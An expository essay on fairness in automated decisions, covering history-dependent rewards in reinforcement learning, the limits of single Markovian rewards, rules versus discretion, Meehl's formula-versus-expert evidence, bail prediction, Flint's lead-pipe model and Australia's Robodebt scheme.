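The schedule AAAAABBBBB is perfectly fair in the long-term sense but does badly in the anytime sense. A hospital that checks fairness more than once must also decide how to combine the results. It could average them or judge the period by its worst day. It could also let an early advantage for A cancel a later one for B, but then it must record which ward was ahead at each check, because a measure of inequality alone would not show this.

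COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, had a goal that depended on what happened before. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

Alamdari and colleagues also prove when a fixed-size memory is enough. Each party's status must have a limited number of possible values, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to work out the current value by reading the history one step at a time. To check that no ward gets the bed two days in a row, the program only has to remember which ward had it yesterday. To check that neither ward is currently more than one day ahead, the program may need to remember how many days B is behind after a long run in A's favor, and that number has no upper limit. Keeping a count is still practical if the program runs for a limited time.

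Their main experiment used a simulated doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. A program offers it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer is wasted. At each step without waste, the reward is the sum over customers of log(1 + doughnuts so far), which rises most when the doughnut goes to someone who has had few. Some programs kept counts in various forms, and one used a neural network that had to learn what to remember. The researchers' own method, FairQCM, got the best results. After each real step, it calculates what the reward would have been if the earlier counts had been different, and it also learns from those imaginary cases.

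FairQCM also did best in a lending simulation with four applicants in two groups. Applicants in one group started with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and those in the other started with a 90% chance. The bank had to make a 10% profit while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible throughout, which applies a group fairness criterion to a running total. All the methods reached the profit target.

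These simulations are very small. Every method except a program that acted at random had some kind of memory, so the results are better evidence about which kind of memory helps a program learn than about how much fairness it loses without one. The benchmark for the doughnut shop was a turn-taking rule that the researchers wrote by hand, and in a case that simple, the shop would do better to use the rule than to train a program.

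### How much of the past to keep

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that a full count grows for as long as the program runs. Suppose ten people can each gain up to one unit per step, and the program tracks their totals in whole units. After 10,000 steps, each total has about 10,000 possible values, so there are about 10^40 combinations, and training will cover hardly any of them.

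They propose reducing the weight of the past by a fixed proportion at every step:

new total = γ × old total + today's gain

With γ = 0, the program counts only today's gain, and with γ = 1 it counts all past gains in full. For any value in between, a total cannot exceed the largest possible daily gain divided by (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that limit is 100 units, so the ten people's totals have about 10^20 combinations, which is still an enormous number but does not grow with time. A gain loses half its weight after about 69 steps at γ = 0.99, and after about 7 steps at γ = 0.9.

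Suppose ward B opens ten days after ward A, and A has had the bed every day until then. If past days count in full, B gets the bed for the next ten days. With γ = 0.9, A's ten days count as only 6.5 when B opens, and B overtakes A on its fifth day. Kumar and Yeoh use a similar example to argue that full compensation can be unfair to the earlier arrival, whose use of the bed deprived no one.

In their experiments, ten agents competed for two items at each step. Two agents nearly always had a high need for an item, so a program that considered only immediate need would keep serving them. The researchers trained each program for a million steps, in episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps, and gave fairness 90% of the weight in the reward. Programs with a full count did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than programs with no memory. Programs with a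 discounted count could still learn at that length. The best value of γ depended on the measure of fairness. A γ of 0.9 was enough when the measure was the product of everyone's totals, but the program needed a longer memory (γ = 0.99) when the measure was the total of the worst-off agent, because most decisions did not change the reward.

This is good evidence that discounting helps, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. The calculation about combinations assumes that the program treats each combination separately, whereas a neural network can generalise from one to another. Kumar and Yeoh also compared discounting only with raw totals and with no memory. Alamdari and colleagues tested a method that recorded how far each customer was ahead of the one with the fewest doughnuts. Under a fair policy those numbers stay small without discounting, so a similar memory might also have worked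 in long episodes.

Discounting also involves a moral choice. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily, but that doesn't show they are right to. When B simply opened later, nobody wronged it, and letting A's head start fade seems reasonable. Letting it fade would be harder to defend if A's staff had kept B out. At γ = 0.9 per year, a bank's refusal twenty years ago would have 12% of its original weight, and a Riverside family would have lost most of its claim just because nobody had acted on it. The transplant system restored lost waiting time at full weight, however long ago the patient had lost it. Kumar and Yeoh accept that a full count is especially relevant in fields such as healthcare and education, where correcting old disparities is crucial.

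### Thresholds and weighted sums

The hospital may have several aims, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a designer can combine several rewards into one and still rank every policy in the same order. Let J1, J2, …, Jk be the expected totals that a policy earns under k different rewards, and let the goal be any rule that ranks policies by those totals. They prove that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so:

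R = w1·R1 + w2·R2 + … + wk·Rk

A designer can therefore combine the rewards only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them.

Two of the goals use thresholds. One is to pass as many thresholds as possible, where a policy passes a threshold if the relevant total reaches a set value. The other is to maximise J2 provided J1 reaches a set level, with policies that fall short ranked by J1. A single Markovian reward cannot express either goal, except in trivial cases such as when every policy passes or none does.

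Suppose ward A now uses the bed for short procedures and treats two patients a day in it, while ward B treats one. Each morning the program gives the bed to ward B with a fixed probability.

| B's average share of days | Patients treated in 100 days | Thresholds passed (40% for B, 130 patients) | Rank if the goal is most patients, provided B gets 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 1 | 4th |
| 40% | 160 | 2 | 1st |
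| 60% | 140 | 2 | 2nd |
| 90% | 110 | 1 | 3rd |

Each day moved from A to B means one fewer patient, and a weighted sum puts a fixed value on that exchange. If the weights make the exchange worthwhile once, it is worthwhile every time, and the 90% policy ranks first. If they make it a loss, the 20% policy ranks first, and if they balance exactly, all four policies tie. No choice of weights ranks the 40% and 60% policies above both the 20% and 90% policies.

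With a threshold, the value of a day for B has to change as B's share grows. If the goal is to treat the most patients provided B gets 40%, a day for B is worth any number of patients until B reaches 40%, and nothing after that. If the goal is to pass as many thresholds as possible, only the day that takes B past its threshold has any value.

Even one pass-or-fail test on a policy's average result causes the problem if some policies pass and others fail. The city's rule for inspecting homes avoids it by testing one home at a time. A designer could reward the program for visiting homes above the 30% threshold and penalise it for visiting the rest.

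### Ranking every policy or choosing one

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate chose this strict standard because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the better of two imperfect policies higher.

A less demanding standard requires only that the reward make one desired policy the best. A Markovian reward can always do this if the policy is fixed and deterministic, meaning that it always prescribes the same action in a given state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. However, the designer must already know the right action in every state, and this reward penalises a trivial mistake as heavily as a disastrous one.

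The 40% policy in the table uses a lottery every morning, so it is not deterministic. A reward that makes it optimal must value both wards' days equally, and then every other share is optimal too. If the hospital adds a five-day calendar to the state, it can replace the lottery with a schedule that gives B the second and fourth days. This schedule is deterministic, so some reward makes it the best policy. But the theorem also applies to the larger set of states, and no Markovian reward will rank all the other policies as the hospital would.

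### When a better memory is not enough

A counter works when the goal depends on what has happened in the current run. If B must get at least four of the next ten days, the program can keep a tally and earn a reward of 1 on the tenth day if B has had at least four. Memory can also help the program act cautiously. A hospital might prefer a certain gain of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is better on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, at the usual rates of discounting, a Markovian reward cannot express the standard forms of caution. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the program has already gained, and a running total in the state would supply that information.

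Some goals about probabilities can't be expressed by scoring each history, even with a perfect memory of what happened. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) considers the goal of making something happen with at least a certain probability, with no credit for exceeding it. Suppose the hospital wants B to have at least a 50% chance of getting the bed on the first day. If the score is x when B gets the bed and y when A does, and B's chance is p, the expected score is px + (1 − p)y. As p increases, this rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so it can't jump at 50% and then level off. To express the goal, the designer has to average over histories first and then apply the test, for example by giving a policy 1 if p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

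*Constrained optimisation* handles thresholds on averages directly. The designer keeps the rewards separate and asks for the policy that treats the most patients while giving B at least 40% of the days. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that finding the right weight for B's days is not enough, because every share of days scores the same at that weight, so maximising the total score doesn't single out 40%. The program can adjust the weight as it learns, raising it while B has less than 40% of the days and lowering it while B has more.

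The reward then changes during training. This fits a result in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), which shows that a fixed reward cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems. A practical disadvantage of the method is that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose some actions at random. The blog post points out that this makes decisions harder to explain and accountability less clear.

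Some goals depend on what could happen, even if it never does. For example, the hospital might want to always be able to admit an emergency patient. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment that the designer fully understands. But the designer would first have to identify every state in which the hospital could no longer admit an emergency patient. Except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses the goal in every environment.

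### Are these goals reasonable?

A defender of single rewards could reply that the goals are at fault. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles on a finite set of outcomes satisfy four axioms of rationality exactly when they amount to maximising an expected score. The 50% guarantee for B must therefore violate at least one axiom. The economist John Harsanyi used similar assumptions in 1955 to argue that a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' welfare, and Skalse and Abate describe their own theorem as analogous to his. Subramani and colleagues ask whether the goals or the axioms are unreasonable.

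The guarantee seems easy to defend. Only one patient can have the bed, so 50% is the highest chance that both wards can have at once. The jump at 50% is harder to justify, because it treats a 49% chance as complete failure, much as the city's rule ignored a home at 29%. A smooth curve that rises quickly around 50% would avoid this. The goal would still not be a weighted sum, but Skalse and Abate suggest that standard learning methods could be adapted to such goals.

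### A limit of one format

Skalse and Abate established a limit of the Markovian reward, which is one format among many for stating goals. None of these results proves that equity can't be stated formally. Skalse and Abate had to define their threshold goals exactly before they could prove anything about them, and each definition takes only a line or two of algebra. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formats and concluded that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. An institution that wants to guarantee something to each group may therefore have to accept a method that is harder to train.

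It will also have to decide what the counter should count. In the hospital, a day for A and a day for B were equally valuable because the patients were equally ill. If B's patients are much sicker next month, a program that gives each ward half the days will still be following its goal, and someone will have to notice that the goal no longer fits the patients' needs.

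## Formulas, exceptions and human judgment

Lawyers dealt with rules that don't fit a particular case long before programmers did, and they have argued about how much power to give the person who notices the mismatch. Psychologists later compared experts' judgment with simple formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

### Cases nobody foresaw

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats equity as a kind of justice that is better than legal justice where the law's generality leads to a mistake. He wanted equity to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done. He also calls people equitable when they don't insist on everything the law allows, such as a landlord who could evict a tenant for paying a day late but chooses not to.

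Aristotle's test assumes that the lawgiver would have had an answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted this in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, and by adopting it the lawmaker has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers. But the lawmaker may never have thought about a child's electric toy car, and so never decided whether avoiding a little noise matters more than the child's fun. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its *open texture*. Whoever decides the case has to make that choice themselves.

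An exact number does not remove the uncertainty. The council's 30% is precise, but its rule applies to "rented homes", and an inspector will eventually have to decide whether a houseboat rented by a family counts as one.

A rule can also give a bad result when its meaning is clear. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer considers a restaurant that bans dogs so that they won't disturb the diners. The ban keeps out a well-behaved guide dog and does nothing about other sources of disturbance, so it covers both too much and too little. Like every rule, it relies on a generalisation, in this case that dogs tend to be a nuisance. Schauer thinks something only works as a rule if people follow it even when the generalisation fails. If the waiter may admit any dog that seems harmless, the restaurant's real policy is "no disturbances". On this view, an institution can't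 have a firm rule and also make every exception that would serve the rule's purpose.

### Why keep a rule that gets some cases wrong

Schauer would keep such rules mainly because the people who make exceptions also make mistakes. An inspector who may skip any home that "looks fine" will skip some dangerous ones, and may also favor friends. Rules also save time, let people plan, and settle who has power. A council that writes a firm rule keeps the decision for itself instead of leaving it to the inspectors, as a vague rule would. Schauer thinks whether rules are best depends on how good the decision-makers are and how much harm their errors do.

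*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented American state to show how much planning matters. The state drops its minimum driving age of 16 and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. The age limit was crude, because some 15-year-olds drive well and some 17-year-olds drive terribly, but every family knew when a child could start. Under the new system, parents can't tell whether to buy a car or move somewhere without a school bus, and a teenager the state turns down doesn't know what to change.

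Kaplow favours rules for situations that come up often, because deciding rare ones when they happen takes less effort. He also argues that rules can be complicated, although people tend to compare a simple rule with a standard that lets a judge consider everything. The council, for example, could add a clause about warm walls and burning smells. Each clause takes effort to write and learn, so a sensible institution would write only the common exceptions into the rule and leave the rare ones to a person.

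### Meehl's question

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected the evidence on how often people are right when they depart from a formula. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) states his question precisely. It asks whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately when both receive the same facts about a case with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The formula uses the rates at which those outcomes occurred in the past, while the expert can use any method.

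The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess compared his method's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men each psychiatrist expected to keep parole, 85% and 80% did, compared with 86% for the formula. Of those they expected to break it, 30% and 51% did, compared with 51% for the formula. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, while the formula gave a prediction for every man.

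Two large reviews have since pooled such comparisons. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, covered 136 predictions about health and behaviour in 2000. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 in 2006. Recht gives these shares:

| Review | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 52% | 38% | 10% |

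In the larger review, "better" means a lead of at least five percentage points. The average advantage of the formulas was about 10%, and they won clearly in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula is almost always as good as the expert or better. That summary is fair, but "formulas beat experts" would overstate the result, because close to half of the comparisons in the larger review were roughly ties. Even when the two tie, the formula is preferable if it is cheaper, which it usually is.

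Some people thought the whole comparison was a mistake. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his life make it certain either that he will or that he won't. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had a good answer to the medical version of this argument. If every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn from experience with earlier patients any more than from statistics.

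### The broken leg

Meehl knew that an expert may notice something the formula leaves out. In his example, a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows that will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero.

The broken leg is Aristotle's unforeseen case in a different setting. Meehl said we should test this apparently strong argument for letting people overrule formulas by counting how often they are right when they do. Experts believe they have found such an exception much more often than they really have.

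Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. The staff reverse 100 of them. In ten of these cases they have seen a real broken leg, and they are right to reverse the formula. The other 90 reversals are unsupported hunches, so the formula is right in about 72 of them and the staff in about 18. The reversals replace 72 correct predictions with 28, so the total falls from 800 to 756. At these rates, ten real broken legs offset the losses from at most 16 hunches.

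The balance changes if some errors are worse than others. The city might count a missed hazard as four times as bad as a needless visit, and let inspectors add homes to the list but never remove any. Acting on a real warning, such as a wall that smells of burning, then avoids a penalty of 4. Acting on a hunch about a home with a 10% risk adds 0.5 to the penalty on average, because a 90% chance of a needless visit adds 0.9 and a 10% chance of catching a hazard removes only 0.4. Ten real warnings would now make up for 80 hunches. An institution could reasonably let its staff make exceptions in one direction only, and it should record how they turn out. If a certain kind of exception keeps proving right, the institution can add it to the formula.

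### Why the formula wins

Recht thinks that the method of comparison largely explains the results. His argument, which follows standard decision theory, starts with N people. The file on each person contains some facts, x. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A method makes a prediction p(x), which must be the same for everyone with the same file. A scoring function S(p, y) sets a penalty for each prediction, and the judge of the contest looks at the average:

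average penalty = (1/N) × Σ S(p(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The next step is to sort people by their files. Let n(x) be the number of people with file x, and q(x) the share of them for whom the event happens. The same average is then

Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x)·S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x))·S(p(x), 0)]

with one term for each kind of file. Each bracket involves only one kind of file, so the best method makes each bracket as small as possible. Apart from the prediction, a bracket contains only the penalties, which the judge chose in advance, and q(x), which is a rate. The best prediction for any person therefore depends only on how often the event happens among people with the same file.

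Suppose 30 of a hundred homes with identical files have a hazard, and the penalty for each prediction is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the home has a hazard and 0 if it doesn't. Predicting 30% for every home gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for predicting 20% and 0.25 for predicting 50%. The true rate gives the lowest average penalty of any single prediction. If the penalties are instead 4 for a missed hazard and 1 for a needless visit, minimizing the average penalty means visiting homes whose risk is above 20%, the same threshold the council would get by weighing the two errors itself.

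Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that once people agree to judge decisions by an average, the choice of average determines the best decision. He describes the contest between experts and formulas as "a rigged game".

An inspector can still beat the formula if she knows more than the file contains. Suppose she can smell which homes have bad wiring, and she sorts the hundred homes into 50 where the true rate is 10% and 50 where it is 50%. Her average penalty is 0.17, lower than the formula's 0.21. Meehl's comparison excludes this case because both sides must have the same facts. If she writes down what she smelled, the formula can use it and match her.

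The derivation proves slightly less than Recht suggests when he writes that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". The best prediction uses the rates in future cases, but a formula has only the rates in past cases. Where records are few or the world has changed, an experienced person might estimate the future rate better than the formula does, and the algebra doesn't rule this out. We know from the studies that this rarely happens, but they mostly cover settings with good records.

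Recht himself lists many ways a formula can fail, including missing data and a population that changes faster than the owners update the formula. Technology companies retrain their systems constantly, while medical risk formulas may stay the same for decades. He also warns that staff who defer to software all day lose their skills. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and that formulas could take over some of the routine ones.

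### What the formula has won

These studies compared how well formulas and human judges predicted the same recorded outcome. The evidence therefore shows that formulas are good at meeting a stated objective, but not that the objective matches the decision's purpose, because the researchers fixed the objective before making the comparison.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses courts, which often use tools trained on new arrests to predict new crimes. Black and white Americans commit some offences at similar rates but are arrested for them at different rates, so a tool can predict arrests well but crimes badly. Coston and colleagues argue that people should check whether a tool predicts what they think it does before asking whether it is fair, because fairness is hard to judge without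 knowing what the tool predicts.

Researchers can sometimes test a proxy. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a score trained partly on whether a court later places a child in foster care. Placement depends on officials' decisions, so it could reflect their prejudices more than any danger to the child. But researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, which those officials do not control. This is decent evidence that the score captures some real danger, though families also differ in how readily they take a child to hospital.

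The gap between a formula's objective and a decision's purpose isn't automatically a reason to prefer human judgment. Experts can consider more than a formula does, which can make their decisions better or worse. A parole board that isn't held to a stated objective may be thinking about public safety and mercy, or about how the press will cover its decision.

Recht makes a different point in the expert's favour, that people care more about how a decision affects them than about the average. But an average is made up of individuals, and a method with more errors hurts more of them. Still, a prisoner who asks the board to listen to him may want something besides an accurate forecast, and the average penalty doesn't measure whether anyone listened.

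### Omitted goals in bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of American bail decisions. Judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial by predicting what the defendants would do if released. The researchers trained a program to make the same prediction and simulated a court that used it. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. In another, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime.

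There were no data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which means that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. This let them start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and use the program to select which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare crime under the program's selections with crime under the stricter judge's decisions.

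The other difficulty is that judges may have goals the program ignores. Suppose a judge releases ten working parents who each have a 25% risk of committing a crime, and jails ten single people who each have a 15% risk. A program that considers only crime would swap the two groups and prevent one crime on average, so it would seem to decide better than the judge. But each of the ten families would lose a wage, and the judge may have accepted the additional crime to avoid that. If so, the judge's choices would look like prediction errors only because the comparison left out that goal.

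Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether judges might have been pursuing two such goals, preventing violent crime in particular and reducing racial inequality in jailing. Neither goal could explain the results, because compared with the judges' decisions, the program reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities.

This rules out some flattering explanations of the judges' record, but not the possibility that they pursued goals the data don't capture. For example, the file may not show whether a defendant supports a family or has just found a job. But the gains are so large that hidden goals are unlikely to account for all of them. It is reasonable to conclude that judges make many plain mistakes, and that some unknown share of their apparent mistakes are deliberate choices.

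A simulation also assumes that the court follows the program. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials who disagree with a tool's aims may ignore it. In one large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to software that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers mostly disregarded it. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over bail with a risk assessment in 2017 and has since reduced pretrial detention by 67%. Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that came with them.

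### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues reject the idea that accuracy should decide these questions. They use *predictive optimisation* to mean machine learning that predicts a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college uses predictive optimisation if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, nor does using software that imitates past admissions officers.

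They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County score. They raise seven objections. The table below uses their examples, but its last column adds a comparison they don't make.

| Objection | Example | Do human experts have this problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a useful action | A student who seems likely to drop out may just be moving to another city | Less, if they ask why |
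| The recorded outcome isn't the one that matters | Courts have records of arrests, not of crimes | Yes |
| The training data come from somewhere else | Some places that use one bail tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | Less, if they know the area |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A model with two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which could use 137 | Yes |
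| Technical changes can't remove the conflict between fairness criteria | COMPAS has unequal error rates because its scores are calibrated | Yes |
| Proper explanations and appeals use up the savings | Defendants can't correct the data that COMPAS uses about them | Yes, but they don't promise savings |
| People adapt to the score | Job applicants copy keywords from the advertisement into their CVs | Yes |

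The objection about useful actions is the most damaging, because better accuracy can't resolve it. One program trained on hospital records predicted that patients with asthma were at low risk of returning to hospital. This was true because doctors had sent them to intensive care. If a hospital had given them less care because of the prediction, it would have removed the cause of their low risk. A decision based on a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. A higher bail amount can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower more likely to default.

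One reply from defenders of prediction is that Wang and colleagues measure the tools against their makers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A tool can fall well short of those claims and still do better than the person it replaces, and Meehl's evidence suggests that many do. Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would have the same faults or cause other serious harm.

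The evidence for the seven objections is also uneven. Wang and colleagues found that every objection applied to all eight tools, but they rated their evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They blame secretive companies and a lack of research for the gaps. They may well be right, but missing evidence doesn't prove that a tool has a fault.

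Finally, some predictive tools do help. Liu and colleagues, including Recht and the four people who wrote "Against Predictive Optimization", describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising scheme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout seems to have had little or no effect. A widely used sepsis alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These mixed results don't support a general conclusion for or against prediction.

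They do support Wang and colleagues' practical proposal that developers should have to show that a tool works and does no serious harm before anyone uses it. At present, critics have to prove harm afterwards, one tool at a time. The Georgia State scheme could meet the proposed standard because researchers tested it properly. The 2023 draft of the paper went further and called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues instead argue that serious concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms", which is closer to what their evidence shows.

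They also suggest alternatives that keep some of the advantages of a formula. A college could set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among those who meet it, which would more honestly reflect how little anyone can predict. An agency could also use a short points system that staff can calculate by hand. Wang and colleagues cite research that such systems are often about as accurate as machine learning. Burgess's 21 points would qualify, as long as the people who choose the points discuss what the system is for.

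### Flint's lead pipes

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an accurate model, and the results are unusually easy to measure. Flint had switched its water supply to the local river in April 2014 without treating the water properly. The water corroded the pipes that connect homes to the mains, and lead got into the drinking water. The state and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace these pipes, but nobody knew which homes had lead pipes because the city's handwritten records were incomplete and often wrong.

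*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimated the chance of a hazardous pipe at each home from property records, water tests and the results of earlier digging. The researchers sent some crews to homes where the estimates were uncertain, to collect data that would improve the model, and others to homes where it predicted lead. By September 2017, Flint had checked 6,506 homes and replaced hazardous pipes at 4,419 of them, or 68%. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* gives a higher figure, from the researcher Eric Schwartz, of 80 to 82% for homes that crews visited intending to replace a pipe.

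In 2018, a national engineering firm took over and chose homes by its own method. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, report that the share of digs that found a hazardous pipe stayed below 20% every month and was 15% for the year. In the five voting precincts where the firm dug most, about 8% of 1,565 excavations found one. The firm also had the model's predictions for the five precincts where the model predicted the most lead, but it dug there only 74 times, finding lead nearly every time.

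Contractors received $5,000 for each replacement and $3,000 for each dig that found a safe pipe. If a share r of digs succeeds, the cost per replacement is

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

Counting the cost of unneeded digs, each pipe replacement costs about $6,400 when 68% of digs find a pipe that needs replacing, and $22,000 when only 15% do. The city projected that it would spend more than $20 million digging up and reburying pipes that didn't need replacing.

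Webb and colleagues built the model, so they had an interest in this result. The success rate might also have dropped anyway as the city ran out of obvious targets, but the precinct figures count strongly against that explanation, because the most promising areas were still almost untouched. The rate also recovered when the city went back to the model in 2019. However, the model was better at ranking homes than at estimating how many needed replacements. Late in 2016, the researchers estimated that the city needed at least 20,600 replacements. In the spring of 2019, Schwartz expected to find only 2,000 to 2,500 more, which suggests that the early total was much too high.

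### Why Flint set the model aside

Michigan Public reports that the mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted the city to uncover every line, even at homes that probably had copper pipes, to prove which homes had lead. She announced this after crews had exposed only part of some pipes, seen copper and wrongly recorded the whole pipe as safe. She also had political reasons. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in January 2019 that Weaver, under pressure from residents, wanted crews to work in all of the city's wards and dig at every house on a chosen block.

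This is understandable, because residents had complained for months about foul-smelling, discoloured water and officials had dismissed them. Families had little reason to believe an official who now told them, based on a computer model, that their pipe was probably fine. Even a 5% chance of lead is also high for someone using the water to mix a baby's formula.

Flint's programme therefore had two purposes, to remove lead as fast as possible and to give every household proof that its water was safe. The model served the first purpose very well, but no prediction could provide that proof. Digging up a copper pipe isn't a waste when the purpose is proof, because the family learns that the pipe is copper.

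But the two purposes hardly conflicted. If the city was going to check every line eventually, it would do about the same amount of digging in any order, and it could use the model to put the most dangerous homes first. Schwartz made this argument himself when he welcomed the plan to check every line and said the city could use the model to choose which few hundred homes to visit next month. Because the city started in precincts with almost no lead, families elsewhere drank water from lead pipes for longer. If the money had run out, some of them might never have had their pipes replaced.

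Most of Wang and colleagues' objections also don't apply to the model. A pipe is already lead or copper when the model makes its prediction, and the prediction doesn't change it. Crews can check the prediction within hours by digging. Once they know the material, the right action is obvious, and nobody gains by manipulating the score. A court that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend has none of these advantages, so Flint is a good argument for following formulas in similar cases but a much weaker one for following them in bail decisions.

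The city returned to the model after legal action by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group whose earlier lawsuit had led to a 2017 settlement requiring the city to find and replace the pipes. To address the distrust, the researchers and the NRDC then followed a resident's suggestion and published an online map of the city's pipes, described in NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*. Residents can look up their home and see what its pipe is made of, or the model's prediction if nobody has inspected it yet. The site also links to the form that gives the city permission to inspect.

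## Automated decisions without a human check: cases from Australia

In Flint, crews could check a prediction within hours by digging. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government sent hundreds of thousands of people debt notices between 2015 and 2019 based on a rough estimate of their income, and left them to prove the estimate wrong. Since November 2025, the government has used another algorithm to decide how much home care it will fund for each older person, and the staff who interview applicants are not allowed to change the result.

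### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She earns nothing in those 13 fortnights and reports this truthfully. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

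| | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging works if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. It can also miss real debts. A man who is on benefits all year and hides A$200 of earnings every other fortnight owes A$50 for each of those fortnights, but averaging finds no debt because the rule ignores his average earnings of A$100 a fortnight.

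In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, uncovered new evidence.

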